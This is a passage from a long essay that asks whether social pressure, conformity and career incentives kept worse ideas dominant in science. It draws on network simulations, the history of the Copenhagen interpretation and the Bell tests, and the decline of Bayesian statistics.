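This is a good example of a worse practice lasting for decades, but weaker evidence that biased promotion kept it going. Akerlof and Michaillat give no figures on the careers of trainees who preferred smaller operations. Surgeons also had some reason to doubt a matched comparison from one clinic, since the groups might have differed in ways the matching missed. Their opposition to a trial that could have settled the question is harder to defend, but habit, professional pride and fear of doing too little could all explain it without any selection by colleagues.

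### Giving up on a good idea too early

Scientists in the tenure model never change their minds. Open-minded scientists would avoid that problem, but they can still abandon a better theory by accident.

Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives an example with four medical researchers. An old treatment is well understood, and a new one may be better or worse. The researchers put the probability that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better, but each of these two gets a mildly discouraging result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. The chance that both get such a result is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. When all four researchers hear both results, their probabilities fall to 18%, 30%,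 32% and 46%. Nobody thinks the new treatment is better any more, so nobody uses it, and they get no further evidence that could correct the mistake.

If the most confident researcher had seen only their own result, they would have stayed about 56% confident and run another experiment. So the group might have done better if its members had known less about each other's work.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, each scientist shared results with just two neighbours in a ring, and in others everyone shared with everyone. The fully connected groups were faster when they identified the better option, but they settled on the worse one more often. In the rings, a run of unlucky results discouraged only a few people at a time, and somebody usually kept testing the better option long enough to show it was better.

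Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a wider range of settings to see how often this matters. Zollman had given the two options success rates of 50% and 50.1%, which are extremely hard to tell apart. With ten scientists who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. Large groups gained little from the ring even with Zollman's original rates. With 100 scientists, the fully connected group found the better option 99.12% of the time in an average of 20 rounds, while the ring always found it but took 1,977.

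Limiting communication between researchers helps only when groups are small, data are scarce and the options are nearly equally good. Rosenstock and colleagues add that nobody knows which real communities fit these conditions, and that there are better remedies than hiding good data. A field could demand more evidence before dropping a theory, or rely on a few stubborn researchers to keep working on it.

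In a later review, Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that diversity matters little on easy problems. He also cites several laboratory experiments in which limiting the information people shared sometimes helped a group search for good solutions. But Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that mechanisms for preserving diversity can delay agreement on theories that work.

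Assaad, in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, compared several kinds of communication in one simulation and found that sharing evidence generally made groups more accurate. This is compatible with Zollman's result because Assaad's simulated scientists receive new evidence every round whatever they believe, while Zollman's receive evidence about the new treatment only while somebody is using it. A field is therefore more likely to keep a worse theory dominant if evidence about the alternative stops arriving when the field loses interest, as it would for an abandoned drug. Astronomers may keep collecting evidence about a neglected theory because they survey the sky for other reasons.

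### Conforming and copying success

The scientists in Zollman's model choose whatever they think works best. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, modelled scientists who also want to do what their colleagues do. Each scientist estimates how often each of two options succeeds, then adds a bonus k to an option for every neighbour who chose it in the last round and subtracts k for every neighbour who chose the other. The true success rates were 50% and 55%, and each group had ten scientists in a randomly generated network.

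Without conformity, 96% of the groups settled on the better option. With k at 0.1, only 55% did, little better than chance. But a k of 0.1 is a strong preference for conformity. If a scientist has one more neighbour choosing the worse option than the better one, the worse option gains 0.2 relative to the better one, which is four times the real difference between them. Even a scientist who knew both success rates exactly would therefore go along with the majority.

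In some groups, therefore, everyone used the worse option even though some members privately knew the other was better. Weatherall and O'Connor compare this to the case of Charles Maitland, an early eighteenth-century British physician who had overseen a successful smallpox inoculation in Turkey but was reluctant to perform the procedure in front of his colleagues in England. Conformity did less harm when one option was much better than the other, partly because scientists then had more to gain by acting differently from their colleagues.

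Other models of conformity have better outcomes. Weatherall and O'Connor describe earlier work by Zollman in which conforming helps, because following the majority pools many people's independent information. They also describe a model by Mohseni and Williams in which people know that others may be conforming and discount what they say accordingly. The group in this model always reaches the truth in the long run.

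Scientists can also narrow a field by copying whatever seems to be working. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, ran 2,301 simulations of this process. In each, between 20 and 200 simulated scientists ran experiments in an artificial world that had patches of regularity surrounded by noise. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network meant to capture the patterns in the data. Scientists whose theories fitted poorly sometimes copied parts of other scientists' theories, and how strongly they preferred to copy theories that looked successful varied between simulations.

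Louis and Dubova measured a theory's perceived success by how well it fitted the data the scientists had collected, and its actual success by how well it predicted the part of the world its community studied. The scientists consistently overrated their theories, especially in more complex worlds. A stronger preference for copying apparent success correlated with slightly better average perceived success (0.17) but very slightly worse average actual success (−0.05). The spread narrowed considerably, as the worst quarter of theories improved (0.36) and the best quarter declined (−0.57).

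Part of this is almost inevitable, because copying makes theories more alike, which pulls the best and the worst towards the middle. Whether that is harmful depends on what a field needs. Patients may benefit if the worst treatments disappear, even if the best become somewhat worse. In physics, one excellent theory is probably worth more than a hundred slightly less bad ones. Strong copying also made the best theories worse in communities that were good at recognising quality, where the median error of the best quarter was 88, compared with 68 when there was no preference for apparent success.

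The simulated scientists are crude, since each holds only one theory at a time and all those within a simulation copy with the same strength. However, a different kind of model gives some support. Wu (2024), in *Better than Best*, found that groups whose members copy a randomly chosen better solution can outperform groups whose members always copy the best one, because random copying preserves more variety for a while.

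### Selection for weak methods

The tenure trap requires low power, and a field may have low power because its methods are poor. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, argue that competition for jobs can make methods worse even if nobody cheats. In their model, 100 labs test hypotheses, of which 10% are true. Labs can publish new positive results but not new negative ones. Labs that publish more are more likely to found new labs, which inherit their methods with small random changes. Careful work takes longer, so careful labs run fewer studies.

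In Smaldino and McElreath's model, each lab starts out detecting 80% of true effects and wrongly reporting an effect for 5% of false hypotheses. If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses were true, it would publish 80 true findings and 45 false ones. A lab that made the least effort the model allows would publish the same 80 true findings but 600 false ones. It would also test hypotheses faster, so it would publish nearly nine times as many papers over the same period. When Smaldino and McElreath held the detection rate fixed and let effort vary, effort fell over the generations and false findings increased. Replication slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it.

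Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of this in real research. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. Across 44 reviews of papers published between 1960 and 2011, mostly in the social and behavioural sciences, average power to detect small effects was 24%, and it had not risen despite decades of complaints. We would expect this if careers reward quantity, but researchers may also misunderstand statistics, and they acknowledge that the evidence cannot show which explanation is right.

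Selection of this kind doesn't favour the majority's theory. But researchers in a field full of false findings will struggle to tell good research from bad, and a hiring committee that cannot tell them apart has little to counter its own bias.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The most doubtful assumption in Akerlof and Michaillat's model is that established scientists never switch paradigms. They take it from Kuhn, who quoted Planck's principle with approval, but some scientists clearly do switch. In the worked example, the trap disappears if just 1% of the worse paradigm's tenured scientists convert over the course of a career, because the biased tenure decisions set the better paradigm back only slightly at a time. With ε at 0.5, about 7% would have to convert. Conversions in the other direction would matter less, since the better paradigm's small group has few members to lose,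 unless those members converted several times as readily. They might well do so, since they are the ones under pressure to conform.

Fields often have more than two paradigms, and the models give different results for how extra rivals affect the better one. In the worked example, dividing the opposition helps it. Suppose the better paradigm has a 20% share. Against a single rival with the other 80%, it slowly loses, because its candidates get tenure 44.0% of the time and the rival's get it 44.8% of the time. If four equal rivals split the 80% and are as biased against each other as they are against the better paradigm, its candidates still get tenure 44% of the time, but each rival's get it only 35% of the time. In Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations, groups did worse with more options. With k at 0.5, groups that faced five options found the best one 19% of the time, about as often as they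 would by guessing, while groups without conformity found it more than 88% of the time.

The biggest gap is that nobody has measured the parameters. With α and β as in the example, a bias of 0.1 creates no trap, a bias of 0.2 puts the threshold at 22%, and a bias of 0.5 puts it at 39%. Akerlof and Michaillat cite research on peer review, and on what happens to a field after a star scientist dies, as evidence that scientists favour their own school, but they do not derive a value of ε from it. Measuring α and β is even harder, because it requires knowing which paradigm is better. A historian could try to measure them in a dispute that evidence has since settled, by comparing how often each side's students got permanent posts while the outcome was still in doubt.

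## Did social pressure keep the Copenhagen interpretation dominant?

Quantum mechanics is a harder case than breast cancer surgery, because nobody yet knows which side was right. Physicists agree on the equations, which have passed every experimental test, but they disagree about what the equations describe. In the decades after the Second World War, most physicists accepted the Copenhagen interpretation or thought the question wasn't worth their time.

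### The measurement problem

Physicists describe an electron with a wavefunction, a mathematical object that gives the probability of each possible measurement result. The wavefunction changes smoothly, according to an equation that Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926. An electron that might turn up on the left or on the right is in a "superposition" of both. This seems to be more than ignorance about where the electron is, because the two possibilities can interfere with each other like overlapping ripples. But when physicists measure the electron's position, they find it in one place.

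A detector is also made of particles. If Schrödinger's equation applies to it, then after it measures the electron it should be in a superposition of having registered the electron on the left and having registered it on the right. Nobody has ever seen a detector in that state, and the measurement problem is to explain why.

*What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025) sets out the main answers to that question. In the Copenhagen interpretation, a particle has no definite properties until somebody measures it, and the measurement turns its superposition of possible states into a single result. This works well in the laboratory, but it is unclear what counts as a measurement.

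In the pilot-wave theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them. Physicists call these positions "hidden variables" because the wavefunction does not contain them. The drawback is that a measurement in one place can instantly affect a distant particle, which is hard to reconcile with relativity.

In the many-worlds interpretation, Schrödinger's equation always holds and every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. Critics object to the enormous number of worlds, and also say it is unclear what it means to call one result more likely than another if both happen.

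All three interpretations make essentially the same predictions, so the field has almost no power, in the tenure model's sense, to tell better ones from worse ones by experiment.

### How Copenhagen became the default

De Broglie presented the pilot-wave theory at the 1927 Solvay conference in Brussels, in front of most of the founders of quantum mechanics. Wolfgang Pauli, who was close to Bohr, objected that it failed for a certain kind of collision. De Broglie had no complete answer, lost the argument and soon gave the theory up, although Bohm later showed how to meet the objection. His dissent hardly ended his career, since he won the Nobel Prize two years after the conference.

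In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule out hidden variables. An example shows its weak point. Measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives +1 or −1, in suitable units. For two directions at right angles, quantum mechanics also treats the sum of the two spins as a measurable quantity. Physicists can measure it by turning the apparatus to 45 degrees, and the result is always +1.41 or −1.41. Over many electrons, the average of the sum equals the sum of the two spins' averages.

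Von Neumann assumed that averages must add up like this in any hidden-variable theory, even for electrons that share the same hidden variables. But for those electrons the hidden variables fix every result, so the average is the result itself. The two spins would then have to add up to 1.41 or −1.41. Since each spin is either +1 or −1, their sum can only be 2, 0 or −2, so hidden variables looked impossible.

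The mistake is to expect the three results to add up for a single electron. Each measurement needs a different setting of the apparatus, so there is no reason they should, and only the averages over many electrons have to. In the 1960s, the physicist John Bell pointed out that quantum mechanics has this additive property but that it is unreasonable to demand it of every alternative (Freire 2006, *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory*).

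The philosopher Grete Hermann had criticised the same assumption in 1935, and physicists took almost no notice for about thirty years. Prejudice against a philosopher and a woman may have played a part, but there were other reasons. Hermann published in an obscure German philosophical series, and she did not campaign for hidden variables, since she thought on other grounds that quantum mechanics didn't need them. Von Neumann's book was also hard to check for anyone who could not read German. There was no English edition when Bell learned about the proof, so he relied on another author's summary and a German-speaking colleague.

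Reputation probably mattered more than prejudice. In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics must be incomplete, and Bohr published a reply. Kaiser (2025), in *Hippies, Bell tests, and a career studying quantum entanglement*, writes that the reply satisfied many physicists more because a giant of the field had declared that all was well than because it was clear. They were persuaded, though not for a very good reason. Einstein never accepted the reply, and nobody could threaten his career, but he trained hardly any doctoral students who might have continued the argument.

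### Bohm, Everett and Tausk

In 1952 Bohm published two papers in the *Physical Review* showing that a pilot-wave theory could reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics. Von Neumann's proof was supposed to have shown that this was impossible.

By then Bohm had already lost his place in American physics for political reasons unrelated to his theory. He had refused to answer questions from the House Un-American Activities Committee about communist associations, and the authorities charged him with contempt of Congress. A court acquitted him in 1951, but Princeton had suspended him and did not renew his contract. He moved to Brazil, where American officials took away his passport. This explicit political suppression still hurt the theory, because he had to defend it by letter from São Paulo.

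Physicists mostly dismissed the theory itself. Freire reports that Pauli called it "artificial metaphysics" and Heisenberg an "ideological superstructure". In his influential textbook, first published in 1958, Albert Messiah told students that experiments could no longer decide the controversy and that it belonged to the philosophy of science. In an often-repeated story, J. Robert Oppenheimer told a Princeton seminar that if they could not disprove Bohm, they must agree to ignore him, but the story rests on a much later recollection by the physicist Max Dresden.

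Physicists also had scientific objections. Pauli conceded that Bohm's theory was consistent, but he and Heisenberg objected that it treats position and momentum differently, whereas standard quantum mechanics treats them alike. Bohm and his collaborators also had no new results. Freire thinks they unintentionally encouraged the "philosophy" label by stressing the theory's philosophical advantages. A physicist could reasonably have decided to wait until the theory predicted something new. That does not justify calling it metaphysics, which would discourage students from working on it too.

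Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation began as a doctoral thesis at Princeton. The draft treated Copenhagen as only one of several possible interpretations, and Freire notes that the version published in 1957 omitted this. Everett's supervisor, John Wheeler, admired Bohr and wanted his approval. Many-worlds attracted little interest until the 1970s. Everett went into military research and never returned to academic physics, but he had taken that job before the thesis appeared, so its reception cannot have been why he left.

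In 1966, the Brazilian physicist Klaus Tausk wrote a paper at the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste criticising an account of measurement by three Italian physicists. Léon Rosenfeld, a close associate of Bohr and a defender of the orthodox interpretation, had praised that account. The dispute reached the centre's director, Abdus Salam, who wrote to Rosenfeld explaining the affair and referring to the "old battles" of the 1950s. In the same month Eugene Wigner, who had won a Nobel Prize three years earlier, proposed a joint reply to the Italians. He wrote that he was less concerned about himself than about much younger people "whose future careers such statements may hurt". Wigner's letter is better evidence of pressure than most of the later memoirs, because he wrote it at the time and had nothing to gain personally.

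### Bell's theorem

Bell made his living in particle physics and accelerator design. He had admired Bohm's papers since 1952, and when he arrived at Birmingham in 1953 he offered his supervisor, Rudolf Peierls, a talk on either the foundations of quantum theory or accelerators. Peierls chose accelerators, and Bell did not return to hidden variables for ten years. Nobody had forbidden him to work on them, and Peierls may just have been more interested in accelerators.

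In the paper now famous as Bell's theorem, dated 1964, Bell asked whether hidden variables could explain quantum mechanics without any instant influence at a distance. Suppose a source sends pairs of particles to two distant laboratories. The first can measure its particle in one of two ways, with results A₁ or A₂, and the second can do the same, with results B₁ or B₂. Every result is +1 or −1. If the particles carry all four answers with them, and the choice made in one laboratory cannot affect the other, then each pair has a definite value of

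S = A₁B₁ + A₂B₁ − A₁B₂ + A₂B₂ = (A₁ + A₂)B₁ − (A₁ − A₂)B₂

If A₁ and A₂ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first is zero and the second is 2 or −2. So S is always 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs cannot be greater than 2. No experiment can measure all four products on one pair, but physicists can estimate each product's average from a different batch of pairs, as long as their choice of measurement is independent of what the particles carry.

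Quantum mechanics gives a different answer. For suitable angles, the first, second and fourth products average 0.71 and the product with the minus sign averages −0.71, so S comes to 2.83. An experiment can therefore decide between quantum mechanics and every theory of the kind Einstein wanted. It cannot rule out Bohm's theory, in which distant measurements do affect each other. (This version of the inequality comes from a 1969 paper by John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. Bell's original was less suited to real equipment.)

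Hardly anyone noticed Bell's paper at first. Freire found only three papers that cited it before the work of Clauser and colleagues in 1969: one by Bell himself and two letters that missed the point. Murgueitio Ramírez, in *On how Epistemological Letters changed the foundations of quantum mechanics*, adds that every other paper in the same journal issue had at least two citations within three years. Bell's paper had 144 citations by 1982 and more than 2,000 by 2005.

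Stigma cannot fully explain the slow start. Bell had chosen a new journal that folded after four volumes. Bohm did not pursue the theorem after reading a companion paper that referred to it, and de Broglie misunderstood it even after experiments had begun. In July 1969 Bohm helped organise a conference in Cambridge on alternatives to quantum theory, and according to Freire none of the physicists there cited Bell. These were the people least likely to avoid the subject out of embarrassment. Also, 144 citations is a lot for a physics paper, as papers in the *Physical Review* averaged about nine. The theorem went almost unnoticed for five years, then had a small but active following.

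The neglect may have delayed the first test of Bell's theorem. In 1967 Carl Kocher and Eugene Commins at Berkeley measured pairs of photons in almost the way a test requires. They had not heard of the theorem, and measured only at 0 and 90 degrees, where the rival predictions agree. If they had used other angles, they might have tested it five years before anyone did.

### What happened to people who worked on it

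Clauser came across Bell's paper as a graduate student at Columbia in the 1960s. He recalls that several famous physicists there warned him that questioning the foundations of quantum mechanics would ruin his career. One professor, Robert Serber, told him that "no decent experimentalist" would bother to test Bell's prediction. Clauser went to Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher, where the laser pioneer Charles Townes supported the experiment and persuaded a reluctant Commins to assign a student, Stuart Freedman, to it.

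In 1972, Freedman and Clauser reported a value of 0.300 on a measure for which theories like Einstein's allow at most 0.25. Their result was almost exactly what quantum mechanics predicts. Physics Today's *Physics Nobel honors foundational quantum entanglement experiments* (2022) reports that Clauser had hoped to overthrow quantum mechanics.

Clauser never got a permanent academic post. He says that his former adviser wrote to potential employers calling tests of quantum mechanics "junk science". There is also evidence from August 1972, when Shimony told Clauser that the head of the physics department at San Jose had written to a colleague asking whether Clauser's work was real physics.

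However, Clauser was looking for work in the worst job market American physicists had ever known. Murgueitio Ramírez, drawing on Kaiser's research, reports that 1,053 applicants competed for 53 jobs in 1971. An average applicant had a 5% chance, so Clauser's failure to get a job is weak evidence of prejudice by itself. The letter about San Jose is much stronger evidence. A shortage of jobs also makes prejudice more effective, because a department with twenty applicants for each post can reject anyone whose work raises a doubt. Shimony later said that there was plenty of interest in Bell's theorem, but not enough to win a majority vote in a physics department.

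Holt, who tested Bell's theorem for his doctorate at Harvard, remembers a lack of interest in the subject but no stigma, and he went on to a successful career in precision measurement. Several people involved in such work told the writer David Wick that it had not harmed their standing, funding or job prospects, though Freire thinks the documents contradict them. When Edward Fry, at Texas A&M, applied to the National Science Foundation for money to run a test, reviewers told the foundation not to waste money on fruitless pursuits. He later got money from another funder, after adding a supporting letter from Wigner and presenting the test as one of several uses for his equipment.

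When the French physicist Alain Aspect took his plan for a better experiment to Bell in the mid-1970s, Bell first asked, "Have you a permanent position?" Aspect had one, at a teachers' college, and Bell then encouraged him warmly. The implied advice was sensible, but it would have kept younger physicists without such a post out of the subject. Bell knew about the Tausk affair and may have had it in mind.

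Work on the foundations of quantum mechanics was also difficult to publish. Clauser recalls that Samuel Goudsmit, who edited the *Physical Review*, had a policy of rejecting papers on the subject unless they were mathematical and made new quantitative predictions. Murgueitio Ramírez thinks the policy might have excluded even the paper that Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen published in the same journal in 1935. But the policy still allowed experimental work. *Physical Review Letters* published both the 1969 proposal by Clauser and colleagues and the 1972 result. Bell's critique of von Neumann appeared in *Reviews of Modern Physics*, another leading journal.

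Much of the remaining discussion took place in *Epistemological Letters*, a typed newsletter that a small Swiss philosophical association published from 1973 to 1984. Its 36 issues contained more than 170 contributions, including important papers by Bell. The editors invited half-formed ideas and printed replies quickly. Clauser called it an "underground" newspaper, a slight exaggeration, since many contributors also published the same work in ordinary journals.

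The field was small enough to depend on a few friendships. Kaiser found that nearly 90% of the articles on Bell's inequality by US-based physicists up to 1980 came from members of one informal discussion group in Berkeley, the Fundamental Fysiks Group, or from authors who thanked its members for help. Some members also hoped that quantum mechanics would explain telepathy. This probably hurt the subject's reputation, and it gave other physicists a respectable reason to avoid it. But one member's flawed thought experiment turned out to be useful, because several physicists arrived at the no-cloning theorem, which quantum encryption relies on, partly by working out what was wrong with it.

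The field's confidence in quantum mechanics sometimes served it well. Holt and his supervisor, Francis Pipkin, got a result of 0.216 where quantum mechanics predicted 0.266, a gap of nearly four times their stated uncertainty. They could not find an error but decided not to publish, partly because quantum mechanics had been so successful. Like the reviewer in the earlier example, they trusted the experiment less because of its answer. They did circulate the result privately, so others knew it needed checking. Clauser repeated the experiment and found what quantum mechanics predicts, which showed that Holt and Pipkin were right to doubt their result.

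Fry and Randall Thompson confirmed the quantum prediction in 1976. A new kind of laser let them collect as much data in 80 minutes as earlier teams had collected in about 200 hours, so better equipment also helped the field progress. Aspect's experiments followed in 1981 and 1982. In one of them, quantum mechanics predicted a value of 2.70 for S, and Aspect's team measured 2.697. In 2015 three groups each closed the main remaining loopholes in a single experiment, and in 2022 Clauser, Aspect and Anton Zeilinger shared the Nobel Prize in Physics.

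### Large classes and unasked questions

Kaiser has a less personal explanation for why American physicists stopped discussing interpretation. After the war, military funding and the prestige of the atomic bomb drew so many students into physics that the United States was soon producing three times as many physics doctorates as before the war, and later six times as many. Someone who teaches quantum mechanics to a hundred students can mark calculations more easily than essays on what the uncertainty principle means.

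Murgueitio Ramírez summarises the evidence. Kaiser compared lecture notes from 1950s graduate courses across the United States and found that classes averaging 13 students covered five times as much philosophical material as classes averaging 40. In some pre-war textbooks, nearly a quarter of the problems called for an essay. By 1960, interpretive questions made up only about 10% of the problems in most textbooks. Then funding collapsed, and by the end of the 1970s enrolment had fallen to half its peak. According to *Physics Today*, essay questions and philosophical seminars returned along with the smaller classes.

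Professors with philosophical interests may have preferred to teach small seminars, which would produce the same pattern in the lecture notes. But this doesn't explain the revival in the 1970s as easily. Questioning authority also became more popular in the late 1960s, and the first Bell tests gave teachers something new to discuss, so class size was probably one cause among several.

This mechanism doesn't require hostility towards dissenters. It doesn't favour Copenhagen directly, because a course that leaves out interpretation leaves out Bohr's arguments as well as Bohm's. But students still need words to go with the calculations, and the textbook wording usually came from the Copenhagen interpretation. Since the enrolment boom came after the war, the mechanism may help to explain why Copenhagen stayed dominant, but not how it became dominant.

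### Could history have gone otherwise?

The philosopher of physics James Cushing argued in *Quantum Mechanics: Historical Contingency and the Copenhagen Hegemony* (1994) that the Copenhagen interpretation became dominant largely because it came first. Physicists could have worked out Bohm's theory in the late 1920s, since de Broglie already had the central idea and the mathematics was available. Cushing thought that if they had, they might have come to see definite particle paths as normal. Anyone who then proposed that particles have no properties until measured would have had to justify a strange idea that predicted nothing new.

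Some historians reply that there was no single Copenhagen interpretation that could have become dominant. Jedlička, Kos and colleagues (2025), in *Has Anything Changed?*, note that Heisenberg introduced the term only in 1955, while defending his views against the pilot-wave alternative, and that he and Bohr disagreed about matters such as the role of measurement. Don Howard and Kristian Camilleri have argued that the unified doctrine is largely a myth from the 1950s. Bolzenetti, in *There is no Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics*, likewise describes a collection of differing views, and asks which view people are endorsing when they choose "Copenhagen" in a survey.

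Physicists could not agree on what Bohr meant, which is a good objection to the idea that one precise theory defeated another. But they could still agree that he had settled the matter. Bell and Michael Nauenberg wrote in the 1960s that the typical physicist thought the questions had long been answered, and expected to understand the answer fully if he could spare twenty minutes. This attitude can discourage research even when physicists don't agree on a doctrine.

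Another reply is that the rivals had not earned more attention. The philosopher Norwood Hanson, whom Freire (2016) quotes in *Contemporary Science and the History and Philosophy of Science*, wrote in 1959 that an interpretation as successful as Copenhagen left "little practical warrant" for alternatives. When Bohm and Jeffrey Bub proposed a theory with its own testable consequences in 1966, Costas Papaliolios of Harvard tested it within a year and found no sign of the predicted effect. According to an article in CERN Courier, all existing hidden-variable theories also break the symmetry central to relativity, and extending them to quantum fields is cumbersome. This is a serious drawback because modern particle physics consists largely of quantum field theory.

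Hanson's argument is weaker than it looks because the success came from the equations, which Bohm's theory shares. Bohm's theory also proved useful in a way its critics did not expect. Bell found his theorem while trying to understand why the theory needed influences at a distance. A theory that only a handful of people work on will naturally be less developed than its rival, so neglect could explain some of the trouble with quantum fields. But physicists have had seventy years since Bohm's papers, and relativity has been an obstacle for the theory from the start, one that more researchers might not have removed.

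The Bell tests confirmed quantum mechanics. The professors who told Clauser that he would find nothing wrong with it were correct, and Bell himself expected the same result. The tests ruled out the kind of theory Einstein had hoped for, but they do not favour Copenhagen over Bohm or Everett, since all three predict the results. The majority was still wrong to think the experiment pointless, because it helped establish entanglement, a link between distant particles that is now the basis of quantum computing and quantum encryption.

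Cushing's claim is impossible to test directly. It seems plausible that Bohm's theory would have had many more supporters if it had appeared earlier, but much less certain that it would have stayed dominant once physicists tried to combine it with relativity.

### What physicists think now

For the centenary of quantum mechanics in 2025, *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers who had recently published work involving the theory, and 1,101 people answered. Gibney reports that 36% preferred the Copenhagen interpretation, 17% epistemic approaches (in which the wavefunction represents only information), 15% many worlds and 7% the pilot wave. Only 24% thought their preferred interpretation was correct. The others considered it adequate, or just the best or most useful one they knew.

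About 7% of those contacted replied, and people who care about interpretation were probably more likely to reply. But *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same figure for Copenhagen, 35.7%, from 1,675 people who answered an open survey in *Physics Magazine*. Many worlds was the next most popular named interpretation, at 11%, though more people had no opinion.

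Who gets asked can matter enormously, as the earlier polls that Jedlička and colleagues collected show:

| Poll | People | Copenhagen | Pilot wave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workshop in Maryland, 1997 | 48 | 27% | 8% |
| Conference in Bielefeld, 2013 | 76 | 4% | 63% |
| Physicists at eight universities, 2016 | 149 | 39% | 2% |
| *Nature*, 2025 | 1,101 | 36% | 7% |

The organisers of the Bielefeld conference, "Quantum Theory Without Observers", had mostly invited people who shared the aim in its title, which is a small example of selection.

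In *Nature*'s survey, only 20% of those who had done research in philosophy or quantum foundations chose Copenhagen, compared with almost half of experimental physicists. As with the philosophers of religion, the difference could arise before anyone studies the arguments, because a student who is content with Copenhagen has little reason to spend a career on foundations. It could also arise because people abandon Copenhagen once they think about it carefully, as its critics may conclude. Following the same people over time would help to separate these explanations, but *Nature* surveyed them only once.

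CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) breaks survey answers down by career stage and finds a range of views in every generation. If Copenhagen had survived mainly because older physicists trained under the stigma still held the posts, we would expect support for it to be concentrated among senior physicists and to fade as they retire, but there is no obvious sign of that. The comparison is not decisive, because the survey reached only people who still publish and would have missed anyone who left physics in 1972.

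Copenhagen has the largest share of support, at 36%, but that is not a consensus. No comparable poll exists from the 1950s, so it is unclear how much opinion has changed and how much physicists have become more willing to admit to unusual views. Jedlička and colleagues attribute Copenhagen's continuing lead to its place in teaching and to its practical appeal, since it lets physicists get on with their work without adding other worlds or guiding waves. Physicists who prefer it because it is practical did not come to that view through social pressure, though they may never have studied the alternatives.

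Filtering explains the low standing of quantum foundations from about 1950 to 1980 much better than it explains why physicists preferred Copenhagen to its rivals. Copenhagen was already the default by the mid-1930s, before the large classes and the collapse in jobs, because of its early success, real objections to the pilot wave, Bohr's authority and a misleading proof. The later bias was against the whole topic. It affected both Clauser and Shimony, although they disagreed about whether quantum mechanics would fail, and it was much stronger at Columbia than at Harvard. Such a bias still helps whichever interpretation is already in the textbooks, because fewer people are paid to look for its faults.

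## Why were Bayesian methods a minority approach for most of the twentieth century?

Bayesian statistics lost and regained popularity within a century, so explanations for its standing are easier to test than in the case of quantum mechanics. An early form of it was the standard way to draw conclusions from data until the 1920s. By 1950 most statisticians preferred other methods, and Bayesian methods did not become common again until the 1990s. If social pressure was the main reason for their unpopularity, that explanation should fit these dates at least as well as the alternatives do.

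### Twelve tosses of a coin

Suppose someone tosses a coin and gets nine heads and three tails. The usual way to test whether the coin is biased towards heads is to calculate a p-value, which here is the chance that a fair coin would give a result at least this favourable to heads.

If the plan was to toss the coin twelve times, such a result means nine or more heads. This happens in 299 of the 4,096 equally likely sequences, so the p-value is 0.073.

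But perhaps the plan was to stop at the third tail, which came on the twelfth toss. A result at least as favourable to heads now means that the third tail takes twelve or more tosses. This happens when the first eleven tosses include at most two tails. Of the 2,048 possible sequences of eleven tosses, 67 meet this condition, so the p-value is 0.033. Researchers conventionally call a result "significant" if its p-value is below 0.05, so the same tosses are significant under one plan and not under the other.

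A Bayesian asks how probable the tosses are under each hypothesis. Suppose the coin is either fair or lands heads 75% of the time. The ratio of the two probabilities is

(0.75⁹ × 0.25³) / 0.5¹² = 4.8

There are 220 possible sequences of nine heads and three tails under the first plan and 55 under the second, because the second requires the last toss to be a tail. This number multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so it cancels. Someone who started out 50% confident that the coin was biased should therefore end at 83% under either plan.

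*The likelihood principle* takes this example from *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)* (Lindley and Phillips, 1976). Bayesians think the example shows a defect in p-values. The experimenter's intentions had no effect on the coin, yet if the experimenter forgot the plan, nobody could calculate the p-value, even with a perfect record of the tosses.

Frequentists judge a method by how often it would mislead people in repeated use, and they consider a method defective if it ignores the plan for when to stop collecting data. Someone who tosses a fair coin and recalculates the ordinary p-value after every toss will eventually get one below 0.05. They could then stop and report that result, misleading readers who don't allow for the repeated checks.

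Bayesian calculations resist this trick only with a suitable prior. With the two hypotheses above, a fair coin has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever producing evidence of 20 to 1 against fairness. But if a Bayesian spreads their belief evenly over every possible degree of bias, with no special weight on exact fairness, an experimenter who keeps tossing a fair coin can eventually make them 97.5% confident that it favours heads.

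Frequentists also object that the answer depends on what each person believed beforehand. A sceptic who started 1% confident that the coin was biased would end at about 5% after seeing the same tosses that took someone else to 83%.

### How the older method lost its place

Thomas Bayes, an English minister, described a special case of this reasoning in an essay published in 1763, after his death. The French scientist Pierre-Simon Laplace developed it much further from 1774. People later called it "inverse probability", because it involves reasoning backwards from data to causes. Laplace usually started by assuming that every possible value of the unknown quantity was equally likely.

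Fienberg (2006), in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become "Bayesian"?*, describes how George Boole, John Venn and others attacked that assumption in the nineteenth century. Practical statisticians kept using inverse probability, largely because nobody had offered them a systematic alternative.

Ronald Fisher learned inverse probability as a student at Cambridge and moved away from it between 1912 and 1922. His 1925 book *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* gave scientists a set of significance tests that needed no prior. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson then developed hypothesis testing, which has researchers decide in advance how often they will accept a false alarm. Fisher quarrelled bitterly with them, but a mixture of the two approaches soon replaced inverse probability.

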